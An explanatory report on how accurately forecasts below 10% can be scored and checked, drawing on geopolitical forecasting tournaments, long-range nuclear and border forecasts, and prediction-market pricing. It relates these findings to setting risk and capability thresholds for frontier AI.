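# How accurate are low-probability forecasts, and how should they inform AI risk thresholds?

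## How forecasts below 10% are scored, and what a risk threshold is

A probability forecast is an estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how likely an event is. Governments and companies use these forecasts for rare, large harms such as reactor accidents, epidemics and, more recently, damage that an advanced AI system might cause or help someone cause. Many of these estimates are below 10%, and different forecasters' estimates can differ by large factors.

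Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release an AI system, and asks two forecasters how likely the release is to cause a disaster that kills a million people. One says 1% and the other says 0.01%. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives an expected toll of 10,000 for the first forecast and 100 for the second. If the regulator tolerates a chance of up to 0.1%, it must refuse the release under the 1% forecast but may allow it under the 0.01% forecast. If it tolerates up to 5%, it may allow the release under either. The regulator therefore needs to know whether either forecast is accurate, whether anyone could check that, and whether the decision depends on the exact number. A forecast may be accurate even if nobody can show that it is, and an inaccurate one does little harm if every plausible value leads to the same decision.

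### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 5% chance, about 5% of them should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and a forecaster who knows nothing else can use it as a forecast.

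A forecaster can have perfect calibration but no discrimination, which is the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become Pope. Someone who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred wins, but gives no information about which one. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, among them the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win against a forecast of 10%, but the forecasts are more useful because they show which cardinals are more likely to win.

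Simple accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, is an even worse guide to rare events. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, describe the case of John Finley, a US Army sergeant who published 2,803 tornado predictions for the spring of 1884. More than 96% were correct. But tornadoes followed on only 51 of those occasions, a base rate just under 2%, so predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy did not measure Finley's skill at predicting tornadoes. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, while about two would have if he had issued them at random.

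### The Brier score and the log score

The standard remedy is to score the probability itself. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score for use on weather forecasts. In its usual modern form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. Brier's example was a set of ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.095 after halving to convert from his 0–2 scale to the modern 0–1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.21.

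The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and MacKay (2025) separates the two in *Who has the best probabilities?*. The average score equals the score of the base-rate forecast, plus a term for calibration error, minus a term for discrimination. In the conclave, the base-rate forecaster scores 0.0099. The better-informed forecaster's calibration error adds about 0.0005 to that, and their discrimination subtracts 0.0019, which gives a score of 0.0085.

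That example also shows that a forecaster can get a low Brier score on rare events without any skill. Always stating the correct base rate *b* gives a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips, 0.0475 for events at 5% and 0.0099 for events at 1%. A forecaster's score should therefore be compared with the score of the base-rate forecast on the same questions.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. A forecast of 5% scores −0.05 if the event doesn't happen and −3.0 if it does. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9 and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity, which leaves the forecaster's average at minus infinity however well they do on other questions.

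Both scores are "strictly proper", a term that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define by the forecaster's incentive: honest reporting of one's real probability gives the best expected score, and nothing else does as well. So neither score tempts a forecaster to shade an answer. They differ in how much an error costs, and below 10% the difference is large. Take an event whose true probability is 1% and which would kill a million people:

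| Forecast | Average Brier penalty for the error | Average log-score penalty for the error | Expected deaths the forecast implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 | 100,000 |
| 1% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite | 0 |

The last three rows of the Brier column hardly differ. The penalty for understating the danger tenfold is less than a ten-thousandth of a point, and the penalty for calling the event impossible is about the same. Overstating the danger tenfold carries a penalty a hundred times larger than understating it tenfold. But anyone who plans using these forecasts will misjudge the expected loss by a factor of ten whether the forecast is ten times too high or ten times too low.

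The Brier score can favor a forecast of zero over one that is somewhat too high, and Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this disqualifies it. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of zero gets a better average score than a forecast of 25%, even though ruling out the event is disastrous if it occurs. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better average score than any forecast more than twice the true value. They use the example of a 0.1% probability, comparable to what seismologists estimated for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. If that were the true probability, a model that ruled out the earthquake would get a better average Brier score than one that gave it a 0.3%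 chance.

The problem gets worse when a tournament mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but stays at the baseline on the even-odds questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. Another who stays at the baseline on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions averages about 0.10 and wins. A good overall score can therefore come almost entirely from questions in the middle of the scale, so it doesn't by itself show that a forecaster's 1% forecasts are accurate.

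Jewson's answer is the log score, which he calls the log-likelihood. It does better here because, by MacKay's formula, it penalises small errors near 1% about 25 times as heavily as the same errors near 50%. But it is also sensitive to mistakes by judges, who sometimes record the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one set of questions that an automated system resolved. If judges wrongly record even one non-event in a hundred as having happened, events with a real probability of 0.01% will seem to occur about 1% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly says 0.01% will look overconfident. Serafini and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should reflect the task, and they favour the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk. That seems right for catastrophes, but it means "more accurate" has no single meaning. *Choosing a Strictly Proper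 Scoring Rule* compared many such rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions vary greatly with the rule.

### How many events a check needs

Any scoring method needs enough outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 200 independent events. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 10 should occur, with a standard deviation of the square root of 200 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3. The count will fall within two standard deviations of 10, from about 4 to about 16, roughly 97% of the time. Observed frequencies from 2% to 8% are thus compatible with perfect calibration at 5%.

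The count can also fall within this band when the forecasts are wrong. If each event's true probability is 2.5%, half the forecast, the count will still be between 4 and 16 about three times in four. Two hundred resolved questions, all at the same probability, are a lot of evidence by the standards of the field, but they usually aren't enough to detect a twofold error.

Lower probabilities take more events to test. In the example of the regulator's two forecasters, if each of 200 events had a 0.01% chance of occurring, almost certainly none would occur. But even if each had a 1% chance, there would be a 13% chance that none would. About 300 events would have to pass without one occurring to make 1% hard to believe, and about 3,000 to make 0.1% equally hard to believe.

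MacKay calculates how many questions it takes for skill to outweigh luck when two forecasters compete on Brier scores. If one gives the true probability of 50% and the other is off by ten percentage points, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. By the same formula, if the true probability is 1% and the worse forecaster says 0.1%, it takes about 2,000 questions to reduce that chance to 2%, even though the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The log score reduces the number to about 1,100, which is still hardly practical. Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two scores, so that evaluators can conclude that the data are too few to prefer either forecaster, which will often be the correct conclusion for probabilities around 1%.

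All of this assumes that events are independent, but in real question sets they seldom are. Paleka and colleagues point out that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about its period. Two hundred questions that all depend on one war or pandemic carry far less information than 200 independent questions, so the range of compatible counts is wider.

### Rounded numbers, ranges and thin evidence

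People often decline to give a forecast such as 0.7%, and their reasons may differ. A coarse credence is a probability stated only to the nearest of a few categories, such as "remote" or "under 15%", though the forecaster may have a sharper number in mind. Words are the coarsest form. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context. Such rounding loses real information in geopolitical forecasts, and below 10% it can lose nearly everything that matters, since "under 15%" covers both of the regulator's answers and probabilities a thousand times smaller than either.

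An imprecise credence is a degree of belief represented by a range or set of probabilities, with no single value preferred. If a person's credence is "between 0.01% and 1%", any single number chosen to represent it depends on the method used. The arithmetic midpoint is about 0.5%, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.1%. The usual scoring rules can't grade the range itself because, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out, they assume a precise forecaster, whose belief is one probability distribution.

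A forecaster can also give a precise number based on very little evidence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, represents the probability of an event by a distribution and reports the mean as the forecast. Two forecasters might both put the probability of some kind of accident at 1%, but the first has evidence equivalent to 100 past cases and the second 10,000, so the first's distribution is wider. Their forecasts, and the expected losses that follow from them, are identical. If ten new cases then arrive and one is an accident, the first forecaster should move to about 1.8% and the second only to 1.01%. The spread of the distribution therefore affects how much a decision-maker would gain by waiting to learn more, but it can't be inferred from the 1% alone.

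### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and uplift

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a stated size, or on how much an AI system may raise that probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the fullest treatment of the idea for AI, says the likelihood can be a number, a range such as 1–5%, or a word such as "likely". Somebody estimates the risk and compares it directly with the limit. If the estimate is above the limit, more safeguards and a new estimate are needed. If the estimate is a range that includes the limit, a further rule is needed to reach a decision.

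A capability threshold, also called a capability trigger, is a level of AI ability that requires safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these thresholds as the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks. Testers can measure what a model does far more easily than they can estimate how it will be used. A capability threshold doesn't need to include a probability, and often doesn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% for quantified risk tolerance because it described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attached no probability to any specific risk.

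Koessler and colleagues propose using the probability earlier, when a company decides where to set the capability threshold. The company would first set a risk threshold, then map the ways a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. They think risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable, particularly for low-probability, high-impact events.

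Capability is often linked to risk through uplift, the factor by which access to an AI system multiplies a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. The risk that uplift adds depends on the person's chance without the system. Fivefold uplift adds eight percentage points to a 2% chance of success, but only 0.04 points to a 0.01% chance. Koessler and colleagues therefore want limits on added risk to be set in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

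So a threshold that is checked by testing may still depend on a low-probability forecast. Suppose a company will accept adding at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a particular kind of attack. It expects ten attempts a year and thinks each would have a 0.01% chance of success without AI, or about 0.1% a year in total. The model may then at most double an attacker's chance of success. If the true chance per attempt is 0.001%, the same limit allows the model to multiply it by eleven; if it is 0.1%, the limit allows an increase of only a tenth. An error in the company's forecast would therefore lead it to set the wrong limit on uplift, even if its tests measured uplift perfectly.

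## Geopolitical tournaments and the value of fine detail in low probabilities

Much of the evidence on how well people forecast world events comes from tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how IARPA paid five university groups to predict hundreds of events of the kind that intelligence analysts follow, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or changes in the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The groups could use any method, and the group with the best Brier score won.

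### The Good Judgment Project and its questions

The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, won the tournament. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups, as Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Its forecasters were volunteers from professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, who earned $150 to $250 if they stayed for a year and made at least 25 forecasts. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability. They could change a forecast as often as they wished until the question closed.

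At the end of each year the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called "superforecasters", in elite teams. If luck had produced their scores, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept their accuracy two years in a row. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* compares the best of them to someone who always gives one outcome a 93% probability and is right 93% of the time, for a Brier score of about 0.065. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that on more than 400 questions the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

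But these questions came from the middle of the probability scale. IARPA's question writers looked for events that they estimated in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely. They thought questions outside that range were so easy that they wouldn't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give the example of asking whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow, which virtually everyone would get right. The screening left a moderate base rate. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that a group of 44 superforecasters made predictions on 123 events in the tournament's second year, and 23 of those events (19%) occurred.

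Forecasts below 10% are still common in the record, in part because the questions had deadlines. One question asked whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before April 10, 2013. A forecaster might reasonably have said 30% in January and, if no troops had moved, 2% in the first week of April because little time remained. An engineer who gives a reactor a 2% chance of a serious accident is estimating something that was unlikely from the start, and may have no deadline or recent news to help. Skill at the first kind of forecast may not carry over to the second.

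### How much accuracy rounding costs

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use the episode to introduce a long dispute over numerical forecasts. Many foreign policy analysts prefer words because they think world politics is too complex for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. The official guidelines for US intelligence analysts divide the probability scale into seven verbal categories. If world politics is that complex, replacing exact forecasts with these categories shouldn't make them less accurate.

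Friedman and colleagues tested this on the Good Judgment Project's data. They used 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from the 1,832 people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. They calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts, then moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated the score again. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They measured the loss from rounding as the percentage by which the score got worse. If a group's score on a question rises from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss is 25%. Because forecasts on the same question share an outcome, Friedman and colleagues treated each question as a single observation, which reduced the sample size to 380.

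The table gives the mean cost across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven official categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
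| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding to two or three categories made every group less accurate. Rounding to seven made little difference for most people, but superforecasters lost a good deal of accuracy when the seven categories were equal in width instead of the official ones. The official scheme's bottom category covers only 1–5%, plus forecasts of zero, which Friedman and colleagues added to it. The equal scheme's bottom category covers 0–14%. The official scheme also has wider categories elsewhere, so the bottom category isn't the only difference, but the comparison suggests that much of the superforecasters' loss came from merging forecasts below 5% with forecasts of around 10%. Once those were separate, the remaining detail improved their Brier scores only a little.

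To see who could use fine distinctions, Friedman and colleagues also estimated the number of equal categories at which further detail stopped making a statistically detectable difference to a person's scores. For the average superforecaster, it was 11.3. Practice, probability training and working in a team all predicted a higher number, while education, numeracy and cognitive style predicted almost nothing after adjustment for accuracy. The test was conservative, so some people may have made finer distinctions than it could detect. Still, eleven equal categories are each about nine percentage points wide, and the lowest contains nearly every probability that matters for catastrophic risk.

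### The lowest category

The most relevant result for low probabilities is the one for forecasts from 0 to 14%. Rounding to seven equal categories changes all of these forecasts to about 7%. Positive figures in this table mean that rounding made the score worse.

| Group | Brier score, mean change | Brier score, median change | Log score, mean change | Log score, median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
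| Superforecasters | +85.8% | +32.2% | +70.4% | +55.0% |
| All forecasters | +3.4% | −0.5% | −1.1% | −7.5% |

Rounding reduces superforecasters' accuracy far more in this category than in any other. In the category around 50%, the mean loss of accuracy was only 1.8%. Across all forecasters, rounding low probabilities slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%. An ordinary forecaster who said 1% or 2% would typically have done about as well, or better, by saying 7%.

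The 85.8% largely reflects the low starting scores of forecasts near zero, so it doesn't show that superforecasters' judgments are most precise there. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% has an average Brier score of 0.0099, and rounding the forecast to 7% adds 0.0038, an increase of 38%. Moving a calibrated forecast of 50% by the same distance also adds 0.0038, but to a score of 0.25, so the increase is 1.5%. The loss of accuracy is the same in both cases, and the percentages differ by a factor of 25 because the starting scores do.

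Averaging the percentages makes the problem worse, because it gives the most weight to the questions that forecasters found easiest. Suppose superforecasters' low forecasts score 0.001 on one question and 0.30 on another, where an event happened that many of them had thought very unlikely. Rounding might raise the first score to 0.005, which is 400% worse, and lower the second to 0.27, which is 10% better. The average change is then 195% worse, even though the total score has improved. The median of 32.2% is much less affected by this, so it's the better number to quote. But it doesn't reflect how badly forecasters did on the worst questions, which are the main concern with catastrophes.

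On the log score, which does penalise such failures heavily, the superforecasters' mean loss of 70.4% was not statistically significant, although the median loss was. To avoid infinite penalties, Friedman and colleagues also had to change every 0% forecast to 1% and every 100% forecast to 99%, which together made up 19% of the data. The log results therefore can't show whether the people who said zero should have said 1% or 0.01%.

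The study measures the value of detail and provides only loose evidence about calibration. Rounding a forecast of 1% up to 7% worsens the average Brier score whenever the events happen less than about 4% of the time, the midpoint of the two numbers. The superforecasters' result therefore suggests that events they gave about a 1% chance happened less often than that midpoint. A true rate of 0.1% or 3% would have produced the same result. The result shows that superforecasters could tell very unlikely events from fairly unlikely ones, which is more than skeptics of numerical forecasts expected, but it doesn't support a threshold that treats 1% and 0.1% differently.

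Two features of the data further limit the result. Friedman and colleagues count a forecast of 3% that something will happen as a forecast of 97% that it won't, so the figures for the bottom and top categories are the same by construction and don't show whether forecasters were better at one end. The average forecast was also made only 76 days before its question closed. About an eighth of forecasts were what Friedman and colleagues call "lay-ups", within five points of certainty and less than two weeks from the deadline. Detail still added value when they analysed the lay-ups and the longer-range forecasts separately, so easy last-minute forecasts don't explain the result. But the longest horizons in the data were still short compared with the years or decades that estimates of catastrophic risk usually cover.

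### How often near-zero forecasts come true

Moore and colleagues measured calibration over the project's first three years, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. They compared people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%), compared with an average of 9 points in earlier research. People who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained people in teams by 0.7.

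The errors were largest among the most confident forecasts. People declared themselves certain in 7.8% of forecasts, yet the outcomes they had ruled out happened 16% of the time. Outcomes to which they gave a 5% chance happened 10% of the time. Forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than forecasts between 86% and 95%, and those made early in a question's life did especially badly. So an ordinary participant's change from a 10% to a 2% chance of a surprise carried almost no information, which explains why rounding did not reduce ordinary forecasters' accuracy in the lowest category. People with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one.

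Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters of the second and third years, so their figures don't show whether the best forecasters share this fault. The closest evidence is in Karvetski (2021), *Superforecasters*, a white paper from Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions. Karvetski compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public who had answered the same 108 questions on the company's open website. When members of the public gave forecasts near zero, averaging 0.4%, the events happened 6.5% of the time, about sixteen times as often as forecast. Karvetski writes that this pattern is "notably absent" among superforecasters and that readers can take their forecasts at face value.

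The white paper's numbers support a weaker claim. Superforecasters' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 6.8 for the public. An error of that size is negligible for a forecast of 40%, but for a forecast of 1% it could mean that the true rate is 2.4%, or close to zero. The average covers the whole probability scale, so the error near zero may well be smaller, but Karvetski shows the superforecasters' observed frequency there only as a point on a chart.

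Friedman and colleagues, Moore and colleagues, and Karvetski do not print a table of how often events happened when superforecasters gave them 1%, 3% or 8%. *Compromising improves forecasting*, which reanalyses the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, notes that they are public, so anyone could calculate such a table for the original tournament. It would probably be less informative than the size of the dataset suggests. Even 200 questions at 5% are usually too few to reveal a twofold error, and the tournament had only a few hundred questions across the whole probability scale. Having thousands of forecasts on the same questions hardly helps, because a single surprise counts against everyone who said 2%.

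Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb, are frank about this gap. They write that nobody has tested whether the project's methods of selection and training work for extreme risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. Nor does skill on one subject guarantee skill on another: in a later tournament, superforecasters were especially prone to underestimate progress in AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

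### Forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

One small study covers much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the Good Judgment Project, asked specialists and other highly educated people about events up to 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last period ended in 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

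In both 1988 and 1997, the forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates were countries such as Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Brazil, and terrorist groups counted as a single candidate. In 1997 the forecasters also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, by secession, war or negotiation. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997 there were 34, including eleven specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

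Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where change is slow but not vanishingly rare. They left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji because including them would have pushed the base rate toward zero and made everyone look accurate. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change.

The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One rule gives every event a probability of zero, and the other gives it the actual base rate for its subject and period. The second is a demanding standard because nobody could have known those base rates in advance.

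| Subject and period | Base rate | Always forecast zero | Always forecast the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
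| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists easily beat both rules and also beat the non-experts. On borders, both groups beat the rules, but the specialists had no advantage over the non-experts. The weakest result is in the first row, the only one with a base rate far below 10%. There the specialists only matched the two rules, while the non-experts did worse than both and would have scored better by answering zero every time.

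The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from discrimination. Over 25 years, they gave an average of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. Calibration was good in both groups and hardly differed. Tetlock and colleagues think that a specialist may only have needed to know a few things about each country, such as whether it had an active weapons program, whether it felt under mortal threat, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. They suspect that secession and border wars have no equally reliable warning signs.

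They also checked whether the ranking depended on how history turned out. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, which they considered the most plausible alternative, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, the border specialists would still have been level with everyone else.

Errors in the low forecasts went in both directions. The five-year forecasts for nuclear status averaged about 6%, while the events happened in about 4% of the cases that people judged. (The 4% is higher than the 2% in the table because more people answered in 1997, when the list included the one event of this kind.) The five-year forecasts for borders averaged about 7%, while borders changed in 10% of cases. These errors are fairly small for hurried guesses about distant countries. Because they went in opposite directions, no single correction, such as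 doubling every low forecast, would have helped with both subjects.

These results rest on very few events. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. They account for five positive outcomes among the 42 nuclear questions because Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in two different years. The five-year result depends entirely on Pakistan's 1998 tests. The significance tests treat all 126 combinations of country, survey year and period as separate observations, although a country that tested a bomb within ten years had also done so within 25. The specialists' lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

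The answer scale is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in probabilities below 10%. Forecasters had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. When some complained that this was too coarse, Tetlock told them to round down to zero if a probability felt closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and a zero could stand for anything up to 5%. Tetlock and colleagues regret the choice and recommend a continuous scale. They also reset every zero to 1% to calculate the log score, so that score can't recover the lost detail either.

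A coarse scale also hides how small risks build up. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% chance per year comes to 63% over a century. Someone who gave an event 10% over five years and thought the risk was constant should therefore have said 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the formula requires. The same check wasn't possible for those who started at zero, because a risk of 1% every five years, which is 4.9% over 25, would have rounded to zero in all three answers.

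In 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists said 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred in those 25 years, so the specialists have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that one nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed that ranking, with scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others, and a larger gap on the log score. The absence of a war is weak evidence about which group was right. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, far above what either group believed, there would have been about a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years.

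## Prediction markets and contracts priced below ten cents

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, offer much more evidence on forecasts below 10% than the geopolitical tournaments do, provided that a contract's price can be treated as a probability. The tournaments resolved only a few hundred questions, and their organizers avoided events that looked very unlikely from the start. Prediction markets have resolved hundreds of thousands of contracts, many of which traded for less than ten cents.

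A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 7% chance expects to receive seven cents on average, so they should buy at five cents but not at nine. If enough people trade this way, the price should settle near the probability that traders as a group give the event, which is why news reports describe a five-cent contract as a 5% chance. Whoever bets against the event at that price pays 95 cents and receives a dollar if it doesn't happen.

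The favorite-longshot bias means that cheap contracts ("longshots") tend to win less often than their prices imply, and expensive ones ("favorites") more often. Researchers have measured it at racetracks since the 1940s, usually through bettors' returns. If a contract costs *p* and such contracts win with frequency *q*, the average return is *q*/*p* − 1. If buyers at five cents lose 20% before fees, they get back four cents for every five they spend, so the events happen about 4% of the time. The price is then one percentage point too high, an error that would lose buyers only 2% at 50 cents. But multiplying the five-cent price by the number of deaths an event would cause overstates the expected deaths by a quarter.

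### Win rates and losses on Kalshi

Kalshi is an exchange that US regulators licensed in 2020. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where there were trades, prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of each trade gave them 313,972 prices, a third of them between 1 and 10 cents.

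Contracts with higher prices won more often, so the market was informative. But buyers who paid ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned small positive returns.

The 60% is an average that weights a losing one-cent contract the same as a losing ten-cent one, so it doesn't mean that every price below ten cents overstates the probability by the same factor. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the gap between outcomes and prices. It implies that ten-cent contracts win about 8.6% of the time and five-cent contracts about 3.4%, so buyers of five-cent contracts lose 31% before fees. The line must be wrong at one cent, where it gives a win rate below zero, but it suggests that the cheapest contracts have the worst proportional losses.

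The losses also depend on how people trade. A "maker" posts an offer and waits, and a "taker" accepts someone else's offer. Across all prices, makers lost 9.6% per contract on average and takers lost 31.5%. Both groups lost money on cheap contracts, but takers lost more and bought more of them. Takers pay a higher price to be certain of a trade, and during these years only takers paid Kalshi's fee. The fee was 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price. At five cents that is a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the price, compared with 3.5% at fifty cents. Fees therefore take a larger share of the price on cheap contracts, but they account for only a small part of a 60% loss.

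To explain the rest, Bürgi and colleagues built a model of traders who disagree about probabilities. If the traders' beliefs are correct on average, the model predicts that makers earn their best returns on cheap contracts, which is the reverse of what happened. The model fits the data only if the average belief lies between 6% and 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, and it is for probabilities in the middle of the scale, but it is large relative to probabilities near zero. With a pull of 9%, traders would on average give a 9% chance to an event whose true probability is 5%, and a 5.4% chance to one whose true probability is 1%. The model is too simple to justify using these figures as corrections, but they show that a slight bias toward 50% can raise a small probability to several times its true value.

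In every category, year and level of trading volume, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that prices were unbiased, although the bias looked weaker in 2025 than in 2024. One reason professional investors haven't removed the bias by betting against cheap contracts may be that there is little money in it. Even in the busiest tenth of contracts, average trading volume was only about $526,000.

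### Why the Polymarket result changes sign

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used a much larger record, with 588 million trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026 on Polymarket, a market that runs on cryptocurrency. They compared what each buyer paid with what the contract paid out, assuming everyone held their contracts to the end. Their result for purchases below ten cents depends on what they averaged over.

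| What gets equal weight | Average return | 95% confidence interval | Win rate minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

(In the first row, the last column gives equal weight to each contract unit bought, since a buyer can hold many units of the same contract.)

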